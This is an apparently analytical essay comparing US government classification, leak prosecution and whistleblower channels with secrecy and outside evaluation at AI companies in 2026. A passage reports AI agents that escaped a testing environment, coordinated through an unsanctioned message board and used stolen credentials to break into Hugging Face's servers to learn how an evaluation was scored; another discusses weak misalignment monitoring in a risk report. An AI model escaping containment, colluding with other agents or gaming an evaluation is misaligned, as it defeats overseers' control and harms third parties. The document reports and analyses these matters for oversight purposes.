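The official must also set a date or event that will end the secrecy, usually within 10 years and at most 25, though agencies can obtain exemptions for some older secrets. The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about whether something needs to be secret, they are supposed to leave it unclassified.

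Most secret documents get their markings through *derivative classification*, which means carrying over a classification decision that has already been made. Suppose an authorized official decides that the range of a new missile is Secret and records this in a classification guide. An analyst who mentions the range in a memo must mark that part of the memo Secret, and a colleague who repeats the range in a summary of the memo must do the same. Most people with a security clearance may classify documents this way. A document that draws on several secret sources must stay secret for the longest period that applies to any of them.

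Agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions and about 55.2 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2016, according to Price (2017), in *National Archives*. That is roughly 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one, so a single cautious official can affect many documents. The totals are rough, however. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that checks agencies' secrecy practices, later inspected an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents. Most were replies to emails or forwarded emails, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

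The rules let agencies punish officials for classifying too much as well as for disclosing secrets, but agencies almost never punish excessive secrecy. In 2011, J. William Leonard, who had run the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) under George W. Bush, asked the office to seek discipline for officials who had classified a document he considered harmless, but it declined. Prosecutors had based part of a failed Espionage Act case on the document.

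Damaging disclosures and needless secrecy are treated differently because a damaging disclosure may lead to headlines and an investigation, while a needlessly secret memo stays in a safe, where the people who would object to its secrecy cannot read it. An official who is 99% sure that the memo is harmless gains nothing personally by releasing it, and could lose their career if they are wrong. The order's test also favours secrecy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that the test lets officials classify information even when the benefits of disclosure plainly outweigh the harm, because it gives no weight to informed public debate.

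### How much secrecy is unnecessary

In 1997, a bipartisan commission that Congress had set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded unanimously that the government classified too much. Moynihan observed that officials were creating about 400,000 new Top Secret items a year, each of which could supposedly cause exceptionally grave damage if disclosed. The commission wanted Congress to replace the presidential orders on classification with a law, but Congress never did.

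Officials' own estimates of overclassification are high. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House hearing in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he read for the investigation should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under Ronald Reagan, estimated that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

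These are informed guesses. None of the three officials drew a random sample, and they may have meant different things by overclassification. A document can be classified at too high a level, or for too long, and still contain information that deserved protection.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel provides better evidence because it examines actual documents. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and the intelligence and national security staff, so they have no obvious bias against secrecy. Between 1996 and 2019, the panel reviewed 3,168 documents, releasing 32% in full and 43% in part and upholding the agency's decision on 25%, according to slides for the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). In fiscal year 2024, it released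 20 of 33 documents in full and 6 in part.

In 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the contents deserved secrecy. The inspectors also found defects in eight of the nine classification guides they examined, which is more worrying because one bad guide can affect thousands of derivative classification decisions.

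### Who appeals, and about what

The appeals panel does not see a random sample of government secrets, so its record does not show that three-quarters of them are unjustified. Most of its cases start when a member of the public asks an agency to declassify a particular document, the agency refuses or misses a deadline, and the person appeals. Experienced researchers can pick documents they have a good chance of getting.

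A few of these researchers account for much of the panel's work. The National Archives' slides list the three people who received the most decisions from 2015 to 2019. Their appeals covered 412 documents, and the panel released 363 of them (88%) at least in part. LLRX's *Unlocking History* adds that the panel's staff prioritise appeals instead of taking them in order of arrival. They weigh an appeal's age, favour first-time appellants and look for issues new to the panel, so an appeal that could set a precedent may reach the panel sooner than a routine one.

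The age of the documents also makes the figures harder to interpret. In 2024, the panel decided an appeal over documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961 and released them in full. Their contents could have been dangerous in 1961 and harmless sixty years later, so the release shows that the secrecy lasted too long but does not show that officials were wrong to impose it.

Other features of the process could make the panel's figures too low. People cannot appeal the classification of secrets they do not suspect exist, and a panel of officials may be more cautious about releasing information than outsiders. Overclassification appears to be common even by officials' own standards, but nobody knows how common.

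The panel is also slow. In 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others without a ruling and received 34 new ones. At that rate, clearing its backlog of about 1,200 would take 50 years. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains that more than half the backlog exists because agencies missed their own deadlines. Under procedures ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel can send such cases back, and its staff will look for rulings that could settle many appeals at once.

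Those rulings will help only if agencies follow them. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found that its example had not appreciably affected some agencies. ISOO now plans to make agencies confirm that they have added the panel's rulings to their guides.

Employees with clearances can challenge secrecy too. Under the order, they are "encouraged and expected" to do so when they believe a marking is wrong, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Yet only one such challenge reached the panel in 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency, and the panel upheld the agency. Agencies settle other challenges themselves, but a single appeal from the entire government suggests that few insiders think it worthwhile to take a challenge to the panel.

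### Why governments condemn leaks and tolerate them

If officials classify too much and the appeals process corrects few of their mistakes, leaks are one way that needlessly classified information becomes public. The main law against leaking, the Espionage Act of 1917, allows up to ten years in prison for each count. But as of 2013, prosecutors had brought fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in US history, according to the abstract of *The Leaky Leviathan* posted on beSpacific.

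The usual explanation for why so few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and put on trial. Reporters protect their sources, hundreds of people may have seen the document, and a trial can expose more secrets. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) argues that this is only part of the reason. Agencies also seldom use easier punishments, such as taking away a clearance, and the executive branch has not pressed hard for stronger laws. In 2000, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made almost any leak of classified information a felony.

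Pozen's other explanation is that senior officials benefit from a leaky system. They use plants to test a policy before committing to it, to warn a foreign government without making a formal threat, or to take credit for a covert operation without officially confirming it. For years, unnamed officials described American drone strikes to reporters while government lawyers refused to acknowledge the programme in court. Pozen calls a disclosure that falls between a leak and a plant a "pleak", such as when an official is generally allowed to talk to reporters but has no clear approval to disclose a particular secret.

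Planted stories work only if readers can't be sure they were planted. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories a year based on unnamed officials, of which 60 are plants and 40 are leaks. A reader who can't tell them apart should give each story a 60% chance of being planted. If the government then punishes leakers and the number of leaks falls to four, the chance rises to 94%, and readers have good reason to treat every such story as propaganda. An administration that wants people to believe its plants therefore needs some real leaks to continue.

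In a survey that the Harvard scholar Martin Linsky published in 1986, 42% of senior federal officials said they had leaked information to the press. The true share may have been higher, since some people do not count their own disclosures as leaks. But the question also covered unclassified information, so the result does not show that 42% had broken a secrecy law. The Hudson Institute's *Secrecy, Leaks, and Selective Prosecution* cites the highly classified material in Bob Woodward's books as a sign of how freely White House aides and cabinet members talk.

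Sagar (2013) replied that Pozen underestimated the obstacles to stopping leaks. In Sagar's view, presidents have often been unable to stop them because of legal and technological limits, and because strong feelings in American society put political pressure on elected leaders.

Figures that the FBI gave the Senate fit both explanations. Between 2005 and 2009, intelligence agencies reported 183 suspected leaks to the Justice Department. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Investigators did not find everyone they looked for, as Sagar would expect, but the FBI did not investigate about six out of seven reported cases. Some of those cases may have been hopeless, so the low number of investigations does not prove that anyone wanted the leaks to continue.

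The way the government punishes leakers gives Pozen's argument some further support. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave notebooks containing highly classified information to his biographer, and in 2015 received probation and a fine. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent one secret report to a news site, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. The cases differ because the news site published the secrets and the biographer did not. But if punishment depended on the sensitivity of what was leaked, Petraeus would have been treated more harshly.

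### Tougher enforcement

The Obama administration brought more cases against leakers than all earlier administrations combined (American Constitution Society, 2017). One likely cause is that emails, phone records and access logs make it much easier to find out who spoke to a reporter. This explanation fits Sagar's account better than Pozen's.

The government largely left publishers alone. According to *Outlawing Leaks*, after the Pentagon Papers case the government could try to prevent leaks but could not stop the press from publishing what had leaked. The essay argues that later developments have undermined this balance.

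It came under more strain in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Biden-era rules that had stopped prosecutors, with few exceptions, from seizing reporters' records to identify their sources. That October, most major news organizations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept rules under which reporters could lose access for soliciting unauthorized information. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's policy in a lawsuit by the New York Times.

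In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, laptops and watch. They were investigating a government contractor whom prosecutors had charged with illegally keeping classified documents, and told Natanson that she was not the target. A magistrate judge later decided that the court would search the devices itself to keep prosecutors from reading all her sources' messages, but anyone who had spoken to her in confidence still had reason to worry.

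This crackdown is a problem for Pozen's theory if it reduces leaks by senior officials as well as junior ones. If it mainly frightens junior staff, it fits the theory quite well, except that people may eventually become less likely to believe the leaks the administration plants. There is no reliable public count of leaks before and after the crackdown, so it is too early to tell which effect it has had. AI company employees who leak to a reporter also face a new risk, because investigators who seize the reporter's devices for an unrelated case could find the employees' messages.

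### How far AI companies resemble governments

AI companies have the same basic incentive to keep too much secret. A manager may lose their job for approving the release of a damaging document but is unlikely to be penalized for marking a harmless one confidential. Restrictions can also spread from one document to another, as they do in derivative classification. If an incident report quotes one line from a secret training recipe, the easiest way to protect that line is to restrict the whole report.

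Companies have even fewer rules against excessive secrecy.

| | US government | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret | 1,661 authorized officials in 2024, whose decisions others then apply | Managers and lawyers, under rules the company writes |
| What they must show | Identifiable or describable damage to national security | Usually nothing; to sue over a trade secret, economic value and reasonable protection |
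| Rule against hiding embarrassment | Yes, but weakly enforced | No general rule |
| When secrecy ends | Usually within 25 years | When the company chooses, or the secret gets out |
| Appeal against secrecy | A slow panel of officials | None |
| Penalty for leaking | Loss of clearance, dismissal or prison | Dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Pressure to disclose | Congress, courts, voters and records requests | Investors, customers, courts and some reporting laws |

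A company cannot imprison anyone, though prosecutors may bring charges if a disclosure amounts to trade secret theft. Its penalties are milder than the government's but much easier to impose, because it does not have to convince a jury. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had recently dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information after an internal investigation. That is more people than the US government had prosecuted for leaking in its history up to 2013. Agencies also dismiss people without prosecuting them, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, a high chance of losing a job may deter an employee more than a tiny chance of prison.

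Pozen's theory probably applies less well to companies. A government has many agencies and political factions, each with its own reasons to talk to reporters, and its leaders sometimes need to say things they cannot admit to saying. The head of an AI company, by contrast, can announce a result on social media within minutes. A company also has one chain of command, so its leaders can punish leaks that hurt them and ignore those that help.

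Some of the logic about planted leaks also applies to AI companies. When a company announces that its own model is dangerously capable, sceptics may dismiss this as marketing. The same claim is more persuasive from worried employees who speak without permission. A company that silenced its staff completely would therefore make its own warnings easier to dismiss, although executives may not value the added credibility enough to tolerate leaks.

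Companies face a check from investors that governments do not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing must describe the important risks to the business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so the filing may not have to mention a safety failure that endangers other people without threatening the company's finances.

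### What Anthropic withheld from its risk report

A direct test of whether an AI company is too secretive would compare what the public saw with what the company knew. Reviewers at METR, an independent evaluator, came close to doing this in October 2026. Anthropic had published a redacted version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger from its models, and given METR the internal version.

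In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

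Anyone who had read only the public version would therefore have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead readers, since detailed examples of monitoring failures could help an attacker or teach a future model what its monitors miss. Anthropic also gave the unflattering examples to METR and did not use its right to veto or redact METR's review.

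Anthropic let that review appear uncut, so it evidently saw no great danger in telling people that the withheld examples made its monitoring look worse. It could have included the same warning in its own report without printing the examples. On this point, the public version left out more than it needed to, even if each redaction was justified.

Anthropic did give a reason for withholding evidence from a different METR publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help rival AI companies move faster. That is a plausible reason for hiding how a company does its research, but a weaker one for hiding examples of failed monitoring, which would do little to help a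 rival build a better model. Anthropic did not give this reason for withholding those examples.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, including some that were awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The terms also let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers knew that important evidence was missing. They could not judge that evidence themselves, a real loss because METR considered much of it open to several interpretations.

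Some reviews have involved less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The subject probably explains some of the difference, since evidence about how fast a company's research is going is closely related to its secret methods.

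METR has less power than the government's appeals panel, though it works much faster. The panel can order an agency to release a document, and only the president can overrule it. METR can tell readers that a redaction matters, but Anthropic decides whether to lift it. Like the panel's statistics, METR's comparisons are limited to secrets that someone was able to examine. Anthropic agreed to let METR read its internal report, but a company with worse secrets might have refused.

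## Whether authorized channels carry warnings

A worried employee often needs a channel that works even when the employer would rather keep the problem quiet. The US government has been building such channels for its intelligence agencies since the 1970s, when press stories prompted it to start.

### How a newspaper story led to the intelligence committees

On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had illegally spied on antiwar activists and other dissidents in the United States. The CIA already knew that it might have violated its charter, because in 1973 its director had ordered staff to list everything the agency had done that might be a violation. The list, known within the agency as the "family jewels," ran to nearly 700 pages.

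President Ford appointed a commission within two weeks. In January 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to start its own investigation under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee could demand documents and question officials under oath, and it found far more than Hersh had reported. The CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and had opened Americans' mail. The NSA had collected copies of millions of private telegrams, and the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation.

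The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978, Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether agents may wiretap suspected spies inside the country.

A few members of Congress had known part of the story since 1973, when William Colby, the CIA's incoming director, privately told lawmakers who oversaw the agency about the family jewels. In 1975 the House chose one of them, Representative Lucien Nedzi, to lead its own investigation, then replaced the committee after colleagues learned of the briefing. The information had reached people with the power to act through an authorized channel more than a year before Hersh's article, and they had kept it to themselves.

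The new bodies did not end the need for leaks either. The surveillance court had approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records since 2006, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, objected for years, but until Edward Snowden revealed the program to the public, Wyden could say publicly only that Americans would be angry if they knew how the government was interpreting the law.

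### How an intelligence employee can reach Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a way to report classified problems to Congress.

1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. It can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal for reporting. Disagreements about policy don't count.
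2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. But the employee must first notify the agency's head, and must follow the agency's instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

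Despite its name, the 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 prohibited it. But an employee who loses a job or a security clearance generally has to seek a remedy inside the executive branch instead of suing. Courts cannot review the inspector general's decision about whether a complaint is credible.

### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake was a senior NSA executive who believed the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a system for analysing intercepted communications. The NSA had passed over ThinThread, a cheaper system that better protected Americans' privacy. Drake took these concerns to his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. In 2002, three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained about Trailblazer to the Pentagon's inspector general, and Drake became an important source for the investigation.

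The inspector general's classified report, finished in 2004, broadly supported the complaint. The NSA still continued Trailblazer until 2006, at a total cost of more than $1 billion. Meanwhile, Drake had begun talking to a Baltimore Sun reporter. He maintained that none of the information he shared was classified.

FBI agents searched Drake's home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors brought ten felony charges carrying up to 35 years in prison in total. Drake said some of the papers at issue were connected with the inspector general's investigation. The case collapsed in 2011, when Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding authorized use of a computer and received probation. J. William Leonard complained that prosecutors in the case had relied on a needlessly classified document.

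The inspector general found the truth about Trailblazer, so this part of the channel worked. But it took two years, the public could not read the result, and helping with the investigation gave Drake little protection later. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues there helped the Justice Department identify Drake. The prosecution concerned secret papers and contact with a reporter, not the complaint, so it does not show that the government punished Drake simply for using the channel. An NSA employee who followed the case would still have had good reason to avoid inspectors general.

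### The Ukraine complaint

The procedure worked better in 2019, although officials nearly stopped it. On August 12, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and sent it two weeks later to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

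Maguire did not forward the complaint to Congress within seven days. The Justice Department had advised that it was not an urgent concern because it was about the president's diplomacy, not an intelligence activity. On September 9, Atkinson wrote to the intelligence committees that a credible complaint existed and that they had not received it, but he could not tell them what it was about.

Lawmakers learned from Atkinson's letter that a complaint existed, but not what it said. The House committee's chairman subpoenaed it, reporters found out that it concerned Trump and Ukraine, and lawmakers received it on September 25. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate later acquitted him.

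Leaks to the press therefore helped the authorized channel work. So did the fixed deadlines, because Atkinson could point to a date Maguire had missed. The law got the warning to Congress but did much less to protect Atkinson and the complainant. Trump fired Atkinson the following April, and some of Trump's supporters circulated a name they said was the complainant's.

### What AI companies publish about their own channels

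An employee of an AI company who reports a problem internally usually depends on rules that the company wrote and that outsiders often cannot read. In the summer of 2025, *Call on AI Companies*, a post by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reported that five of six leading companies had not published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, the exception, had published its policy only after the outcry over its exit agreements. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

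By January 2026 the situation had improved a little, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic had published a policy for reports that it had broken its own safety framework, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still had not published theirs. OpenAI had expanded its policy from 3 pages to 13. It promised to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it would also check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

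AIWI had made 13 recommendations about OpenAI's earlier policy and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. One concerned the legal team, which had run the reporting channels even though it would also have to defend the company against a whistleblower. OpenAI gave its compliance team the central role instead, but did not explain how independent that team was from lawyers and executives. The policy had no appeal process for employees who disagreed with the outcome, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It also did not promise the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires, though the company may send them anyway.

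The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) rated companies' policies out of 10 in November 2025, before OpenAI's revision.

| Company | Overall | Who has protection | How easily those people can read the policy | Information about reporting to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
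| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received almost the same overall score, but OpenAI did best on access to the policy, while Google and Anthropic did better on the range of people covered. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy was not public at the time, but that the company described its coverage in a survey. Some of Anthropic's high marks may therefore depend on its own description of the policy.

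Ratings of policies also reveal little about what happens to people who use them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a scorecard covering six firms, found that none published results such as the number of reports it received or how it dealt with them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company fixed the problems reported internally or ignored them.

Staff opinions would help fill this gap, but there is little systematic evidence about them. *Call on AI Companies* quotes one insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and another who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. The post does not give how many people AIWI interviewed. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity are also probably more worried than their colleagues, so the quotes show that distrust exists but not how common it is.

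Evidence from other industries is mixed. Three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme first tried to report the problem internally, and evidently still needed to go outside their organizations. According to research that AIWI cites, more than nine in ten cases of corporate retaliation brought under these federal laws involve people who had reported internally. This does not prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting to the government, because far more people may report internally. However, US law sometimes favours people who report externally. The Supreme Court has ruled that the retaliation protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover employees who have reported only to their company.

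### The Hugging Face investigation

Employees can sometimes tell an outside evaluator things they could not safely tell anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

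METR studied the agents' actions and written reasoning and published a detailed report in late August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers.

These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI because they showed that it had failed on a large scale to isolate the agents, but METR could still publish them. Within weeks, the public learned how the attack had happened, without anyone leaking a training method.

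But METR did not discover the attack. OpenAI had already disclosed it, another company was the victim, and OpenAI would have looked bad if it had refused an investigation. The investigation is good evidence that an authorized outsider can explain a known incident, but much weaker evidence that an outsider would hear about an incident the company wanted to hide.

### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information reported at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team.

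Aschenbrenner later gave a detailed account on a podcast, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarized. OpenAI objected to the security memo he had sent to the board and also accused him of leaking a document about preparing for advanced AI. He says he had removed the confidential parts of the document and shared it with outside researchers six months earlier to get their comments. According to him, the only passage OpenAI objected to was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, a timescale he says his team had already discussed publicly.

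OpenAI also told Aschenbrenner he had been unforthcoming during its investigation, because he could not remember everyone who had received the document. He replies that OpenAI could have checked the file's sharing history. He says that investigators asked about his loyalty to the company, and that he refused equity worth almost $1 million because he would have had to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

OpenAI has denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal, but it has not published the document he was accused of leaking. If the document contained only what he describes, the accusation looks like a pretext. If it contained more, OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, but that would not explain why, by his account, the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of the memo. Even less is known about Izmailov's case, because neither OpenAI's specific allegation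 nor a detailed reply from him is public.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures."

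A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI responded that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not explain what each had done. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

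The researchers' accounts are more specific.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing | What he told METR that OpenAI objected to |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She asked to have it removed, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes | Whether OpenAI's records support this |
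| Balesni | The letter does not state one | He removed sensitive details before sharing material with other organizations, and kept his managers informed | What he shared, and who had approved it |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing. The three deny the Astra leak and also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Both sides have obvious reasons to describe events in their own favour. The researchers want to protect their reputations, while OpenAI may face legal limits on what it can disclose about former employees. An independent reviewer could easily check parts of the dispute, but none has published a review. The company's IT records should show whether Wang asked to have access to the executive's email removed, and Balesni's messages should show what he told his managers.

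Wang said the dismissals made it clear to everyone still at OpenAI that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI disputes this interpretation. But because it did not say publicly which conduct it had found unacceptable, employees cannot be sure that ordinary work with an evaluator won't put their jobs at risk.

### How an authorized contact becomes an alleged leak

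OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time." Both statements could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information and a much less clear exception for an evaluator it has asked for help.

Suppose a company tells an engineer to help an evaluator understand why a monitor missed an attack. The evaluator asks how often the monitor had failed before. The engineer sends a chart from an internal report, which also shows how many times the company retrained the model. The company authorized the conversation, but nobody decided whether that covered the chart. The chart counts as part of a successful investigation if the engineer's manager is satisfied, or as a leak if an executive objects a month later.

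Aschenbrenner says that sharing documents with outside researchers for comment was normal at OpenAI, but OpenAI later objected to a particular document. Drake's dispute was about papers that he linked to an official investigation. In each case, the accusation concerned specific documents that a general permission or custom may not have covered.

A company has to limit what employees can tell an outside evaluator such as METR, even when talking to the evaluator is their job. Otherwise, a researcher could hand over a complete training recipe. But if employees learn the limits only when someone is fired, careful ones will ask for approval before answering each question or avoid the evaluator altogether. The evaluator then loses the informal explanations it needs to understand the company's documents, and warnings often first appear in those explanations.

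### Altman's promise

Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on September 12, 2026, that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that, within a week, outside experts had published conditions for such arrangements in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton.

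OpenAI then published its own principles for assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less convincing for a finding that would only embarrass the company.

Anthropic started first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

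On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three will assess whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its tests and monitors would detect it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

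OpenAI is giving three outside groups substantial access. METR can examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought.

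But it is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

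OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy a weaker commitment OpenAI made in a White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had therefore kept the pledge only in part. OpenAI could still fulfil it, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

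The restrictions matter most to an employee who wants to give a warning. Apollo Research may speak freely with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an engineer who fears her managers would have to let the company know she wanted to talk. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what it learned from the employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

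Transluce, under a different restriction, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine those models. OpenAI can also request redactions, though Transluce may report which access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A warning can therefore reach people above the company's managers, but the history of the family jewels shows that the people who receive a warning may do nothing with it.

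### Which channels worked

| Channel | Could the organization keep the warning from outsiders? | What followed for the people involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA briefing of lawmakers, 1973 | Yes, because the lawmakers kept it secret | No reprisal | No public action until Hersh's article |
| Drake and the Pentagon's inspector general | Yes, at first, because the report was classified | Prosecutors later charged Drake | Confirmation of the problem, two years later |
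| Ukraine complaint, 2019 | Only for a few weeks | Trump fired the inspector general | A congressional investigation and impeachment |
| Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board | Yes | OpenAI dismissed him | No publicly known change |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | No, because the attack was already public | OpenAI later dismissed METR's contact | A detailed public report |

In the two channels with the clearest results, an independent recipient could tell outsiders that something was wrong. Atkinson could not describe the Ukraine complaint, but telling Congress that it existed was enough. METR could publish what it found. Independence alone was not sufficient, since the lawmakers whom Colby briefed in 1973 were also independent of the CIA but told nobody.

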